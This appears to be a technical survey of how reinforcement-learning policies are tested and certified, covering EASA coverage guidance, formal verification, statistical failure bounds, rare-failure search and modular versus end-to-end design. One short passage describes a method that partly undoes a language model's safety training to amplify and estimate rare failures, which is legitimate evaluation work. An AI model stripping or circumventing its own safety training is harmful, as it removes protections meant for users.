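In aviation, coverage is becoming part of the evidence manufacturers need for approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on a system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For objective DM-08 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" (quoted by Stefani and colleagues), with the necessary completeness and representativeness. EASA also suggests dividing the domain into multidimensional cells to check how densely the data fill it.

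Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, it still described Issue 03 as proposed.

EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and it wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act.

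DM-08 refers to a test data set, a term that fits an image classifier more easily than a reinforcement-learning policy. Unlike a classifier's outputs, a policy's actions affect which inputs it receives next. Anyone defining a test set for a policy therefore has to specify whether it covers episodes' starting states, all the states they pass through, or both.

EASA's wording also doesn't specify how much completeness is necessary. In an earlier case study with Collins Aerospace, EASA checked combinations of mission pattern and operating environment by looking at how the data were distributed. Stefani and colleagues propose the much stricter rule that tests must reach every relevant cell.

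They tried this rule on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. They used 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until the closest approach, and 9 for the system's previous advice. This makes 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

The other aircraft flew level in all their scenarios, so they used a single bin for its vertical speed. They also used one for the previous advice, whose main purpose is to stop the system from changing its advice too often. This left 192,000 cells.

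They then removed cells where a near-collision was physically out of reach. If the closest approach is τ seconds away and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, a near-collision is possible only when the altitude difference in feet is at most

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

The 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near-collision, and 1,500 feet is the limit of the domain. With 10 seconds left, an aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below can't come close enough for a near-collision. Stefani and colleagues also removed cells where the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

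Their existing simulation data contained 1.97 million records but reached only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%. The data reached 6,455 of the full set of 192,000 cells, with an average of about 300 records in each, but the researchers had ruled out more than two-thirds of those 6,455. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for it, but it shows that a large number of tests can still miss most of the cells. The software also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

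Parts of the reduction that Stefani and colleagues describe as conservative are open to challenge. The system's advice in an encounter may depend on its previous advice, so one test can leave eight possibilities untried. Removing states in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable. A pilot who is below the other aircraft and descending is safe for now, but wrong advice to climb could bring the two together. Such a state may have a large value gap, in which case a designer who ranked states by that gap would keep it in the test set.

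A cell counts as covered once one record falls inside it, even if the system gave bad advice there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Even if the advice at that point was good, the rest of the cell remains unchecked, and a neural network's advice can change between two points in the same cell.

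## Proving or estimating safety inside a chosen region

An engineer can check whether a policy behaves well throughout a region, not only at tested points, by analysing the network mathematically or by running many random trials in the region and calculating a statistical limit on the failure rate. A mathematical proof covers every state in the region, but often can't be produced for a large network. Random trials work on a policy of any size but always leave some possibility of failure.

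*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about a whole run of the policy. It also describes newer methods that map all the states in which a policy chooses badly.

### Proofs about a single decision

Single-step verification takes a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y. The policy violates the requirement if

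there is an x in X such that f(x) is in Y

Suppose the delivery robot has a laser scanner and a person is standing one metre ahead. X could contain every set of readings within 5 centimetres of the correct ones, and Y could contain every output that ranks "drive forward" above the other actions. If no input in X produces an output in Y, the robot will not choose to drive forward here, even if its scanner readings are off by up to 5 centimetres.

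The engineer can define X this way because the scanner's readings are distances. Nobody has a formula for the set of all camera images that contain a person, so proofs about camera-driven policies usually cover only small changes to particular images.

An exact solver turns the network and the forbidden outputs into a system of constraints, then searches the chosen region for an input that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the engineer has a failure to investigate. If it completes the search without finding one, it has proved that the policy never makes the forbidden choice in that region.

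Many of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). If each unit's state were fixed, the solver would have only a linear problem to solve. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

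### Bounding the output without trying every input

A faster approach is to calculate limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. Consider a tiny network that sets the robot's speed y, in metres per second, from the sideways position x of a person ahead, in metres:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The robot stops if the person is directly in front and drives at 1 metre per second if they are a metre to either side. The engineer wants to prove that y never reaches 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

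Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these limits puts y between 0 and 2, which is correct but too loose to exclude 1.5. The calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, although that would require the person to be on both sides of the robot.

Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem:

| Part of the region | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
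| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The speed can't exceed 1 in either part, so the engineer has certified the whole region.

Modern verifiers also track how each unit depends on the input, which sometimes makes splitting unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these linear bounds cancels the x terms and shows, without splitting, that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.

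In larger networks, even these linear bounds are often too loose, so the verifier also has to split the region into pieces. If the output bounds for a piece don't overlap with Y, that piece is safe. If they lie entirely within Y, every input in the piece is a violation. If they overlap only partly, the verifier splits the piece again. As with the cells used to measure coverage, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

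Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers and found that many performed similarly on a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. On policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, bound propagation scaled better than exact solving. All the policies were fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. For larger networks, some methods bound only the probability that an input from the region leads to a forbidden action, so a few inputs may still lead to one.

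### Proofs about a whole run

A robot that is half a metre from a person and moving at full speed can pass a single-step test by braking and still hit them. Multi-step verification therefore includes the environment. The requirement is that

for every starting state in X₀ and every time t, the state sₜ is not a collision

The verifier begins with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the actions the policy could take, and uses the robot's equations of motion to calculate which states could follow. It repeats this for each time step. To avoid missing a reachable state, it rounds each set outwards. If rounding makes the set 10% wider at every step, the set is nearly seven times too wide after 20 steps and may include collisions that can't happen.

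Like importance-driven testing, the proof depends on an accurate model. If the equations assume that people never move faster than 1.5 metres per second, the proof doesn't cover someone who runs out of a doorway.

Some requirements concern the order of events. For example, once the battery is low, the robot must reach the charger before starting another delivery. The verifier has to track which parts of such a requirement the robot has already met, as well as the state of the robot and the building. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

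Control engineers can sometimes avoid calculating each time step by finding a barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state. They prove that h is negative in every collision state and that the robot's actions never take it from zero or above to below zero. A robot that starts with h at zero or above then can't collide. For a person standing still, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b)

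where d is the distance to the person, v is the robot's speed and b is its braking deceleration. This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. It is negative whenever the robot is touching the person and still moving towards them.

A barrier function is much harder to write for a building full of people walking around. Designers can train a neural network to serve as one, but Marzari and colleagues point out that someone then has to verify that network too.

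The delivery robot's memory also makes verification harder, because a verifier would have to consider every memory state that a real history could produce. Existing methods usually approximate these states with a larger set, so they may report a failure that depends on a state the robot could never reach.

### Mapping the unsafe states

A verifier that reports one bad decision gives the engineer little idea of how widespread the problem is. Enumeration methods look for the full set of inputs that lead to forbidden outputs:

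Γ = {x in X : f(x) is in Y}

An exact answer classifies every state in the region as safe or unsafe. Doing this is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Exact methods often divide the unsafe set into so many pieces that the computer runs out of memory.

Approximate methods are much faster. Marzari and colleagues report these results for PREMAP, which calculates bounds on the set, and RF-ProVe, which gives probabilistic guarantees:

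| Task | Method | Share of unsafe set found | Error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| Landing a spacecraft | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
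| Rejoining an aircraft formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

An engineer could use such a map to decide where the policy needs more training, but shouldn't treat the unmarked states as safe, since they may include a quarter of the unsafe set.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first divides the state space into regions that appear safe and regions known to be unsafe. A formal verifier then checks each apparently safe region and relabels it as unsafe if it finds a violation. The policy then needs a shield (a component that overrides dangerous actions) only in the unsafe regions.

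### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of trials in the region. The probability of completing N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If the true failure rate were above the bound, N trials would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 3,000, the bound is 0.1%.

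A test series that includes failures can still support a certificate, but it has to be longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By the same method, one failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes and two failures raise it to 105. The engineer should choose the number of episodes in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the real confidence lower than the stated confidence.

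*Physical AI* also warns that robot trials may not be independent if they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous running. Suppose an engineer runs 100 trials at each of 30 doorways, and whether the robot fails depends only on the doorway. The 3,000 trials then provide no more information than 30 would, so the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, a robot trial counts as incident-free only if someone would have noticed the robot brushing against a person's leg.

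### From one region to the whole task

Every failure happens either inside a listed region or outside the list. This gives a bound on the total probability of failure in an episode:

P(failure) ≤ Σᵢ P(enter region i) × P(failure inside region i | enter region i) + P(failure outside the list)

The two sides may not be equal, because the right-hand side can count an episode twice if the robot fails in two regions.

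Suppose someone steps into the robot's path in one of every 10,000 episodes, and the robot passes 3,000 trials of this encounter. The region's contribution is then at most

1/10,000 × 3/3,000 = 10⁻⁷

To get the same bound from ordinary episodes, the engineer would need 30 million of them without a failure. At 100 a day, that would take about 820 years, whereas 3,000 staged trials would take a month. Because the staged situation is rare, failures in it barely change the average return, but its rarity also lowers the bound, since the failure rate in that situation is multiplied by the small probability that the situation occurs.

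The engineer also has to measure how often the robot enters the region. If it met someone in this way 10 times in 100,000 ordinary episodes, the 95% upper bound on the entry rate is about 1.7 in 10,000, and the contribution becomes 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in their product is 90%.

The chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of regions tested. If an engineer tests 20 regions and wants 95% confidence that all 20 bounds on the failure rate are correct, 99.75% confidence in each is enough. After N trials without a failure, the bound then rises from about 3/N to 6/N, so each region needs about twice as many trials to reach the same bound.

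The entry rate depends on both the policy and the building. A retrained robot that cuts through the lobby might meet people in one episode in 100, which would make the contribution a hundred times larger even if the robot braked just as well. Retraining may also change how it brakes, so the engineer would need to repeat the trials and measure the new entry rate.

Trials must also represent the states in which the robot normally enters the region. If it usually reaches a doorway at full speed after driving down a long corridor, trials that start from rest two metres away may give a misleadingly low failure rate. Starting the trials further back lets the robot arrive with its usual speed and memory. A proof that covers every state in the region avoids this problem because it holds however often each state occurs.

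None of these trials gives information about failures outside the list. Suppose the robot has also completed 100,000 ordinary episodes without such a failure. The upper bound on the last term is then 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 300 times the contribution from people stepping out. More staged trials would barely reduce the total. Reducing the bound on the last term to 10⁻⁷ by testing would require the 30 million ordinary episodes that the staged trials were meant to avoid. To claim a much lower total, the engineer needs a separate argument that the list leaves out very little.

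### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Even within a listed region, failures may be concentrated in a few states. An engineer can test these states more often than they normally occur and then correct for the bias, a method called importance sampling. If a state x has probability P(x) in ordinary use and Q(x) in testing, each failure at x counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures.

Suppose the tester has a person step out in 1,000 of 2,000 episodes, instead of one in 10,000. Each collision with that person then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 failures. If the robot hits the person 10 times, the estimated failure rate from this cause is 10 × 0.0002/2,000, or one in a million episodes.

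*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a region of starting states. In one example, a car had to brake behind another car. A calculation that assumed braking at 8 m/s² had produced a set of supposedly safe starting states, but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s², so some of those states led to collisions. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate roughly which states these were, then drew some samples from that area and the rest from the whole set.

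The 3/N rule doesn't apply to weighted failures, because each trial no longer counts as simply 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues derive a different upper bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − β:

Z̄ + √( 2V ln(2/β)/N ) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Z̄ is the average of the weighted failures, V is their variance, and W is the largest possible weight. Drawing half of the samples from the ordinary distribution keeps W at or below 2. In the braking example, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. Shrinking the gap tenfold therefore took about ten times as many samples, instead of a hundred times as many.

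The advantage disappears if the tests find no failures. With W = 2 and 95% confidence, the formula then gives about 17/N, which is worse than the 3/N from ordinary trials.

### Searches for rare failures

To sample failures more often, the tester has to predict which starting conditions are likely to cause them, which is difficult when there are hardly any examples. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, to train a network that predicted the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then generated many random starting conditions and ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent failed.

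The tested agents drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Find a failure: random → guided | Estimate the rate: random → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 → 5 | 11,000 → 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 → 33 | 510,000 → 15,000 |

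The standing agents had trained for about 300,000 episodes, so finding one failure by random testing could take as many episodes as training. Of 50 versions of a standing agent that were compared, 36 never failed during random testing, so the results gave no way to choose between those 36.

Guidance sped up finding a failure by factors of about 200 and 3,100, but it sped up estimating the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. A search can end after one failure, whereas an estimate has to sample every kind of failure. If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous situations as safe, a limited number of tests will often miss them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

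The method also assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if they don't. They also tried a simpler method, which was to test agents again on the situations that had caused failures during training. This was often efficient, but one agent trained to stand had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others.

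In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to test a self-driving car. Most simulated vehicles behaved like vehicles in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one made a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. Crashes were so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a preliminary task of causing them. The researchers succeeded after removing from the training data the 99.3% of time steps with no immediate danger.

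In a two-lane highway simulation, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. Reaching the chosen precision took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. These test counts exclude the work of training the traffic.

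The estimate is unbiased only if every situation that can cause a crash in ordinary traffic has some chance of occurring in the tests. The experiments varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles but left out conditions such as weather. A car that brakes too late on ice could therefore have a very low estimated crash rate.

More recent searches use diffusion models, which generate examples by gradually removing noise. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model matched the true distribution of driving failures better than an older search method, with a coverage score of 0.80, but missed some very rare failures involving unusual sideways movement. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) shows how to treat guided diffusion as importance sampling, which connects searching for failures with estimating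 their probability.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two ways of searching for failures in a commercial truck's driving software. Both add errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position as that vehicle cuts in. The software plans with rules and optimisation instead of a trained policy, but the searches treat it as a black box, so they could test a neural network in the same way.

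Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs each, a search based on reinforcement learning caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and one based on a diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These results are compatible, because 2,000 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 0.15%. The 94.6% measures how well the search worked, and the truck would crash far less often in normal use.

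The diffusion model found more varied failures than the reinforcement-learning search, which relied on much less likely errors and tended to find the same pattern repeatedly. In four of the nine collisions the diffusion model found, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

When only a few real tests are practical, results from a system that is easier to test can help choose them. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) runs many tests on a simulator or a related policy, then combines the results with a few from the real target to predict where the target will fail. In driving, manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

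A similar approach works for language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a model misbehave more often by partly undoing its safety training, then extrapolates back to the original model's failure rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled responses, plus a scan that needs no labels, it estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

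Engineers can also use the search to decide what to train on. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues trained specialist policies on situations predicted to be high-risk and, in most tasks, kept the original policy for ordinary ones. Failure rates fell by 59% to 67% in walking and manipulation tasks, and by 8% to 25% in benchmarks for robots that follow language instructions.

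A small classification experiment in the same paper illustrates why keeping the original policy can help. Covering ten unusual regions in training instead of one raised accuracy in the nine added regions from 45.4% to 77.2%. But the training set stayed the same size and contained less variety from ordinary cases, and accuracy on those cases fell from 92.4% to 70.8%.

### When a search finds nothing

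A search that finds no failures doesn't certify the region, because the 3/N rule requires trials drawn at random from the situations the certificate covers. Suppose the region contains 1,000 equally likely situations and the robot fails in 100 of them. A search limited to situations near doorways might try 300 situations, miss all 100 where the robot fails, and find no failures. Applying the rule would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 10%. With 300 random trials, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

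Running the search for longer may not help if it keeps returning to the same kinds of situation. An exact solver, by contrast, rules out every input in the region before it stops. A weighted search can also support a certificate if the tester knows how likely each test was and uses a bound that accounts for the weights, as Dietrich and colleagues do. A weighted failure rate of zero isn't enough, because the search may have made dangerous situations too unlikely to appear.

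The simplest solution is to use part of the testing budget to search for failures and the rest for random trials, and to apply the 3/N rule only to the random trials. If the search finds a failure and the engineer retrains the robot, the new policy needs a new set of random trials.

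## Learning everything end to end versus building parts that can be audited

The delivery robot can still fail in a situation that nobody listed, however carefully an engineer certifies the listed regions. A modular design has the same weakness, because a robot built from a mapper, a battery monitor and a people detector will lack any subsystem the engineer left out. Supporters of end-to-end training argue that the robot should instead learn what it needs from reward.

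### The case for learning from reward alone

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent could acquire most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, handle them, and perhaps persuade young children to make less mess. Nobody needs to set a separate goal for each ability, because a robot that lacked one would leave the kitchen dirtier.

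Learning from one reward may also make the abilities fit together. Early Go researchers treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned to handle all of these together.

Silver and colleagues also point out that an agent may need far more knowledge than anyone could build in. A person born in the Arctic has to know about polar bears and ice, and a person born in Africa about lions and savannah. Similarly, one office might have glass doors and another a guide dog that sleeps in the corridor. A robot that learns on site can adapt to either office, even if its designer didn't anticipate both.

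Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, had made a related argument from history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, but general methods that used growing computing power for search and learning eventually did better.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the reward hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The hypothesis is hard to refute because, if a robot never learns to yield, a defender can blame the environment or the training algorithm. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. Their hypothesis is therefore about the abilities a successful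 agent would have, and doesn't predict that any particular training run will produce one. For example, the Go program KataGo learned mainly from self-play, as AlphaZero did, and still mishandled threatened rings of stones.

### What more training would cover

In some cases, learning provably covers everything if experience is unlimited. Q-learning, a simple method, stores a value for every action in every state. In a finite environment, it converges on the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state forever and reduces its step sizes suitably. Sometimes the only reason to use end-to-end training for a safety-critical job is the hope that large networks would approach the same result, and so handle even the situations that no designer listed. We can call this hoped-for property asymptotic comprehensiveness.

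Real training stops after some number of episodes N. If a situation arises with probability p per episode, the chance that training never includes it is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each completing 100 episodes a day, and one episode in 1,000 contains some rare situation. The fleet then meets 100 rare situations a day. How many of these are new to the policy depends on how the rare episodes divide into kinds:

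| Training episodes | New situations per day if there are 1,000 kinds, each 1 in a million | New situations per day if there are 100,000 kinds, each 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37 | 99 |
| 10 million | Fewer than 0.01 | 90 |
| 100 million | Practically none | 37 |

Ten times as much training solves the problem in the middle column but hardly helps in the right-hand column. Engineers rarely know which column describes their building, because to find out they would have to count kinds of event they have never seen.

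The table is too pessimistic in ignoring that a policy may handle a new situation because it resembles familiar ones. It also counts one encounter as enough to learn from, which is seldom true and makes some of the estimates too optimistic. The calculation treats p as fixed, although the visitation distribution changes as the policy learns. A robot that learns early to avoid the storeroom gets almost no further practice there, however long training continues.

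Some mistakes are too damaging for an agent to learn by making them. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need some knowledge before it has any experience, as a newborn gazelle may if it has to run from a lion. A robot can learn from falling down simulated stairs instead of real ones, but only if engineers have put stairs in the simulator.

Even unlimited training optimises only what the reward measures. If the reward counts only deliveries and collisions, a robot may never learn to stop parking across a wheelchair ramp. Silver and colleagues suggest that people could judge an agent's results, which would let the reward reflect problems nobody had written down, but the judges would still have to notice the blocked ramp. End-to-end training therefore moves parts of the designer's list into the reward and the training environment rather than removing them.

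### When the final result is too weak a signal

A network can fail to learn a subsystem that it needs only in rare situations, but it can also fail to learn one that it needs in every episode, because the overall result carries too little information about that subsystem.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) demonstrated this with small images that each contained one sloping line. The network received k images and had to output +1 if an even number of the lines sloped downwards, and −1 otherwise. One part of the network gave each image a score, and a second part combined the scores. The end-to-end version trained only on the final answer. The decomposed version also trained the first part on the correct slope of each line.

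The decomposed version learned quickly for every k tested, with 2,500 training steps. The end-to-end version had 20,000 steps and learned the task for one or two images but made no progress for three or more.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the first part judges each slope correctly 55% of the time, the errors are independent, and the second part combines the judgements perfectly. The final answer is then correct with probability

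½ + ½ × (2 × 0.55 − 1)ᵏ

For three images this is 50.05%. If the first part's accuracy rises to 60%, the final answer's accuracy rises only to 50.4%, so the training signal barely changes even though the network has become noticeably better at judging slopes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised task with random inputs. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest. They show that the part of the gradient that depends on which slope rule is correct shrinks exponentially as k grows. They also measured the gradients in the real experiment and found that, with three or more images, the noise was much larger than the signal.

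Checking whether a count is even or odd is an unusually error-sensitive way to combine subtasks, because one wrong judgement reverses the answer. A delivery robot that gets slightly better at detecting people has slightly fewer collisions, so its reward carries more information than an even-or-odd answer. The decomposed version also required someone to supply the correct slope of every line. For the robot, the equivalent would be recordings with every person's position marked.

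Glasmachers ran an experiment closer to reinforcement learning. A simulated robot had to program five moves in advance to reach a goal in a world with 24 reachable states. One module learned to predict the result of each move, and another learned to choose moves using those predictions. Training both at once succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. When trained separately, both modules learned without difficulty, the first from random moves and the second using a correct model.

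The modules held back each other's training because the first needed varied moves to learn what the world was like, and the second needed good predictions to choose varied moves. In another of Glasmachers's experiments, each additional module in a stack multiplied the training time by about ten. He calls his tasks contrived and offers no general replacement for end-to-end training. Engineers now routinely train much larger networks end to end, so his results show that such training can fail, but not how often it does.

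### How many examples each approach needs

Learning theorists have studied a simpler version of the question, in which a model applies the same rule T times in a row and its training examples contain either every intermediate result or only the last one. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when the examples contain every step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with T, provided that the rule comes from a class of limited complexity. When they contain only the final result, the number can grow in proportion to T.

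*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a lower bound for the second case. For any end-to-end learner, there are rules that require at least on the order of

(dT + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where d measures the complexity of the class, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. A hundred steps can therefore require about a hundred times as many examples as one. For some simple rules, learning from final results is also computationally hard under standard assumptions, even though learning a single step is easy.

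End-to-end learning can also need fewer examples than training the parts separately. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a two-step task in which the first step depends on D unknown bits, but the final answer is the same whatever those bits are. An end-to-end learner therefore needs no examples, while a learner that must also get the first step right may need at least D/2. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the designer has listed a subsystem that the task doesn't require, and training it separately wastes effort.

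These theorems concern models that generate sequences, such as language models, and their bounds are worst-case. They suggest that breaking a task into parts helps most when the task has many steps and the designer has correctly identified what each step must produce.

### What a fixed interface discards

A designer can also choose the right subsystem but have it pass on too little information. Suppose the robot's people detector reports only where each person is standing. Half the people in doorways are looking at their phones, and they step out in front of the robot 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the others. The robot loses 1 point for braking and 100 points for a collision, which happens if it doesn't brake for someone who steps out.

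| What the driving module receives | Best rule | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | Brake for everyone | 1 |
| Position and whether the person is looking at a phone | Brake for people on phones | 0.55 |

A robot trained end to end on camera images could discover the better rule. The modular robot can't, however long its driving module trains, because the detector has discarded the necessary information. In general, if a module receives X from the sensors and passes on g(X), a policy with access to X can match any policy that uses g(X) by calculating g first. The best possible policy with access to X is therefore at least as good as the best one limited to g(X).

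The engineer could add phone use to the interface, but only after realising that it matters. The engineer could also train the modules separately and then continue training the whole robot on reward. That might recover the lost 0.45 points, but the detector's output could drift from "position of each person" towards whatever helps the driving module most. The engineer would then have to test again whether the detector reports each person's position.

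### Guarantees for a chain of subtasks

If the interfaces between the parts are well chosen, success rates for the parts can guarantee a success rate for the whole. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) introduced a method for this, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extended it to agents that observe only part of their environment.

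Each subsystem has a set of entry states I in which it may start, a set of exit states F in which it has finished, a time limit and a learned policy. The designer chooses the first three. The policy meets its requirement if

P(reach F within the time limit | start in s) ≥ p, for every state s in I

A high-level model treats each subsystem as a single action that leads to the next stage with probability p and to an absorbing failure state otherwise. This model is usually tiny, so software can quickly find the best order for running the subsystems. Neary and colleagues prove that if every subsystem meets its requirement, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts.

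A delivery by the robot could consist of three stages:

| Stage | Entry states | Exit states | Required success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the parcel | At the charger, fully charged | Stopped facing the lift, parcel on board, at least 60% charge | 0.99 |
| Take the lift | Stopped facing the lift, parcel on board, at least 60% charge | Clear of the lift on the fourth floor, parcel on board, at least 50% charge | 0.99 |
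| Deliver the parcel | Clear of the lift on the fourth floor, parcel on board, at least 50% charge | Parcel on the right desk | 0.99 |

The whole delivery then succeeds with probability at least 0.99³, or about 0.97. To guarantee 0.95 overall, each stage would need a success probability of about 0.983. A task with 30 stages at 0.99 would be guaranteed only a 74% chance of success.

Multiplying the success rates works even if the stages don't fail independently, because each 0.99 applies from every permitted entry state, whatever happened earlier. An average of 0.99 over entry states isn't enough. Suppose the lift stage has that average because it always succeeds from 98% of its entry states but only half the time from the other 2%, where the robot stands at an angle to the doors. If the first stage always leaves the robot at that angle, the whole delivery succeeds only 0.99 × 0.50 × 0.99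 = 49% of the time.

Each stage's exit states must also fit the next stage's entry states. Neary and colleagues require each exit set to lie either entirely inside or entirely outside every entry set. If the first stage could finish with anywhere from 10% to 90% charge, the planner couldn't determine whether the lift stage was allowed to start.

A stage's entry states have to specify everything that affects its success, including things outside the robot. A broken lift makes the second stage impossible, so the engineer must exclude broken lifts from that stage's entry states. But then the first stage counts as finished only when the lift works, so its success rate falls, and the failure has moved to the first stage without being removed.

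Finally, the robot needs a way to detect when a stage is over. The theorem assumes that it has one, but a robot with limited sensors may be unable to detect whether it has reached an exit state.

### A maze with lava

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a maze of rooms, some of which contained lava. The agent had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, and every move had a 10% chance of going wrong. Each of the 12 subsystems was responsible for crossing part of the maze.

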